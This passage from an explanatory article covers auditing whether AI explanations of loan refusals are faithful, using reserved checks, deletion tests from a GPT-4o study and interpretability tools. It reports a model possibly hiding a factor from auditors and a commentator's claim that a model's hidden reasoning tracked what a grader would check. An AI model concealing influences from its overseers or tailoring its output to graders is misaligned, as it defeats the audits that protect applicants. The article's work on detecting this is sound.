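| None | 3 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| All | 3 | 0.033 | 0.133 |

The paper's proof compares honesty only with hiding everything. In this example, honesty is the better choice of the two once the auditor reserves more than 3.6% of the checks. For hiding a single factor, Zhang and colleagues rely on simulations. With three replacements, the auditor here has to reserve more than 25% of the checks, and 10% would be enough only if the auditor used more replacements. The researchers suggest weighting the reserved checks towards sensitive factors, so the simplest rule for this lender is to check the postcode in every sampled application, whatever the model's rating.

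People can respond to the same incentive. If the auditor tested only the reasons named in refusal letters, staff could avoid adverse findings by naming fewer reasons. The lender's third criterion guards against this by also requiring tests of the inputs that a letter leaves out.

### Keeping and removing the quoted evidence

When a model quotes parts of a document as its reasons, the auditor can run deletion tests on the quotations. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* with GPT-4o, which labelled messages between industrial machines as normal or critical. In a second request, they gave the model its own label and asked it to copy out the evidence, so it wrote its reasons after its answer.

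Every quotation really did appear in the message, which is easy to check but shows only that the evidence existed. Kong and colleagues then changed the messages and asked for a new label:

| Change to the message | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the quoted evidence | The label stayed the same in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the quoted evidence | The label changed in 73.15% of cases |
| Make the single edit that the model proposed to reverse the label | The label changed in 23.43% of cases |

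The quoted fields had some effect on the labels, but each message had only six short fields. Three fields are half the message, and removing that much might change the label whichever fields the model quoted. Kong and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove the same number of unquoted fields.

Removing the evidence changed 95.27% of the critical labels but only 44.19% of the normal ones. The model had instructions to look for warning signs, and removing routine details doesn't create one. Loan approvals may show the same pattern, since they often depend on the absence of problems, which leaves the model no decisive line to quote.

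The low success rate of the proposed edits matters most for refused applicants. If the lender's model writes that someone would have been approved without three gambling payments, the auditor should delete those payments and rerun the model. In this study, more than three-quarters of such predictions were wrong.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity, so they may reveal influences missing from its written reasoning. One of them, the logit lens, translates the values at each layer of a model into the words they make most likely. Zaman and Srivastava used it to trace ideas related to a hint through models whose written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Newer tools describe internal activity in whole sentences. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, the commentator akulakov recounts an example from Anthropic's April 2026 documentation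 for that model. The tool's text referred to what a grader was likely to check, but the written reasoning did not. akulakov takes this as proof of hidden deception, but the tool's text is itself a post-hoc explanation and could be unfaithful too.

These tools need white-box access. Such access helped one team find a language model's hidden objective, but the lender's vendor may refuse to give it. The vendor could instead run the tool itself on test applications from the auditor, some with a planted influence such as the branch manager's note. The auditor would then learn how often the tool finds a known influence and how often it raises a false alarm.

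An auditor needs to know both how often the tool catches a real influence and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose it flags 80% of the refusals that the postcode affected and 5% of those it didn't. If the postcode affected 1% of the lender's 15,400 refusals, the tool would correctly flag about 123 applications and wrongly flag about 762, so only 14% of its warnings would be right. The auditor should change the postcode in each flagged application and rerun the model several times before reporting a finding.
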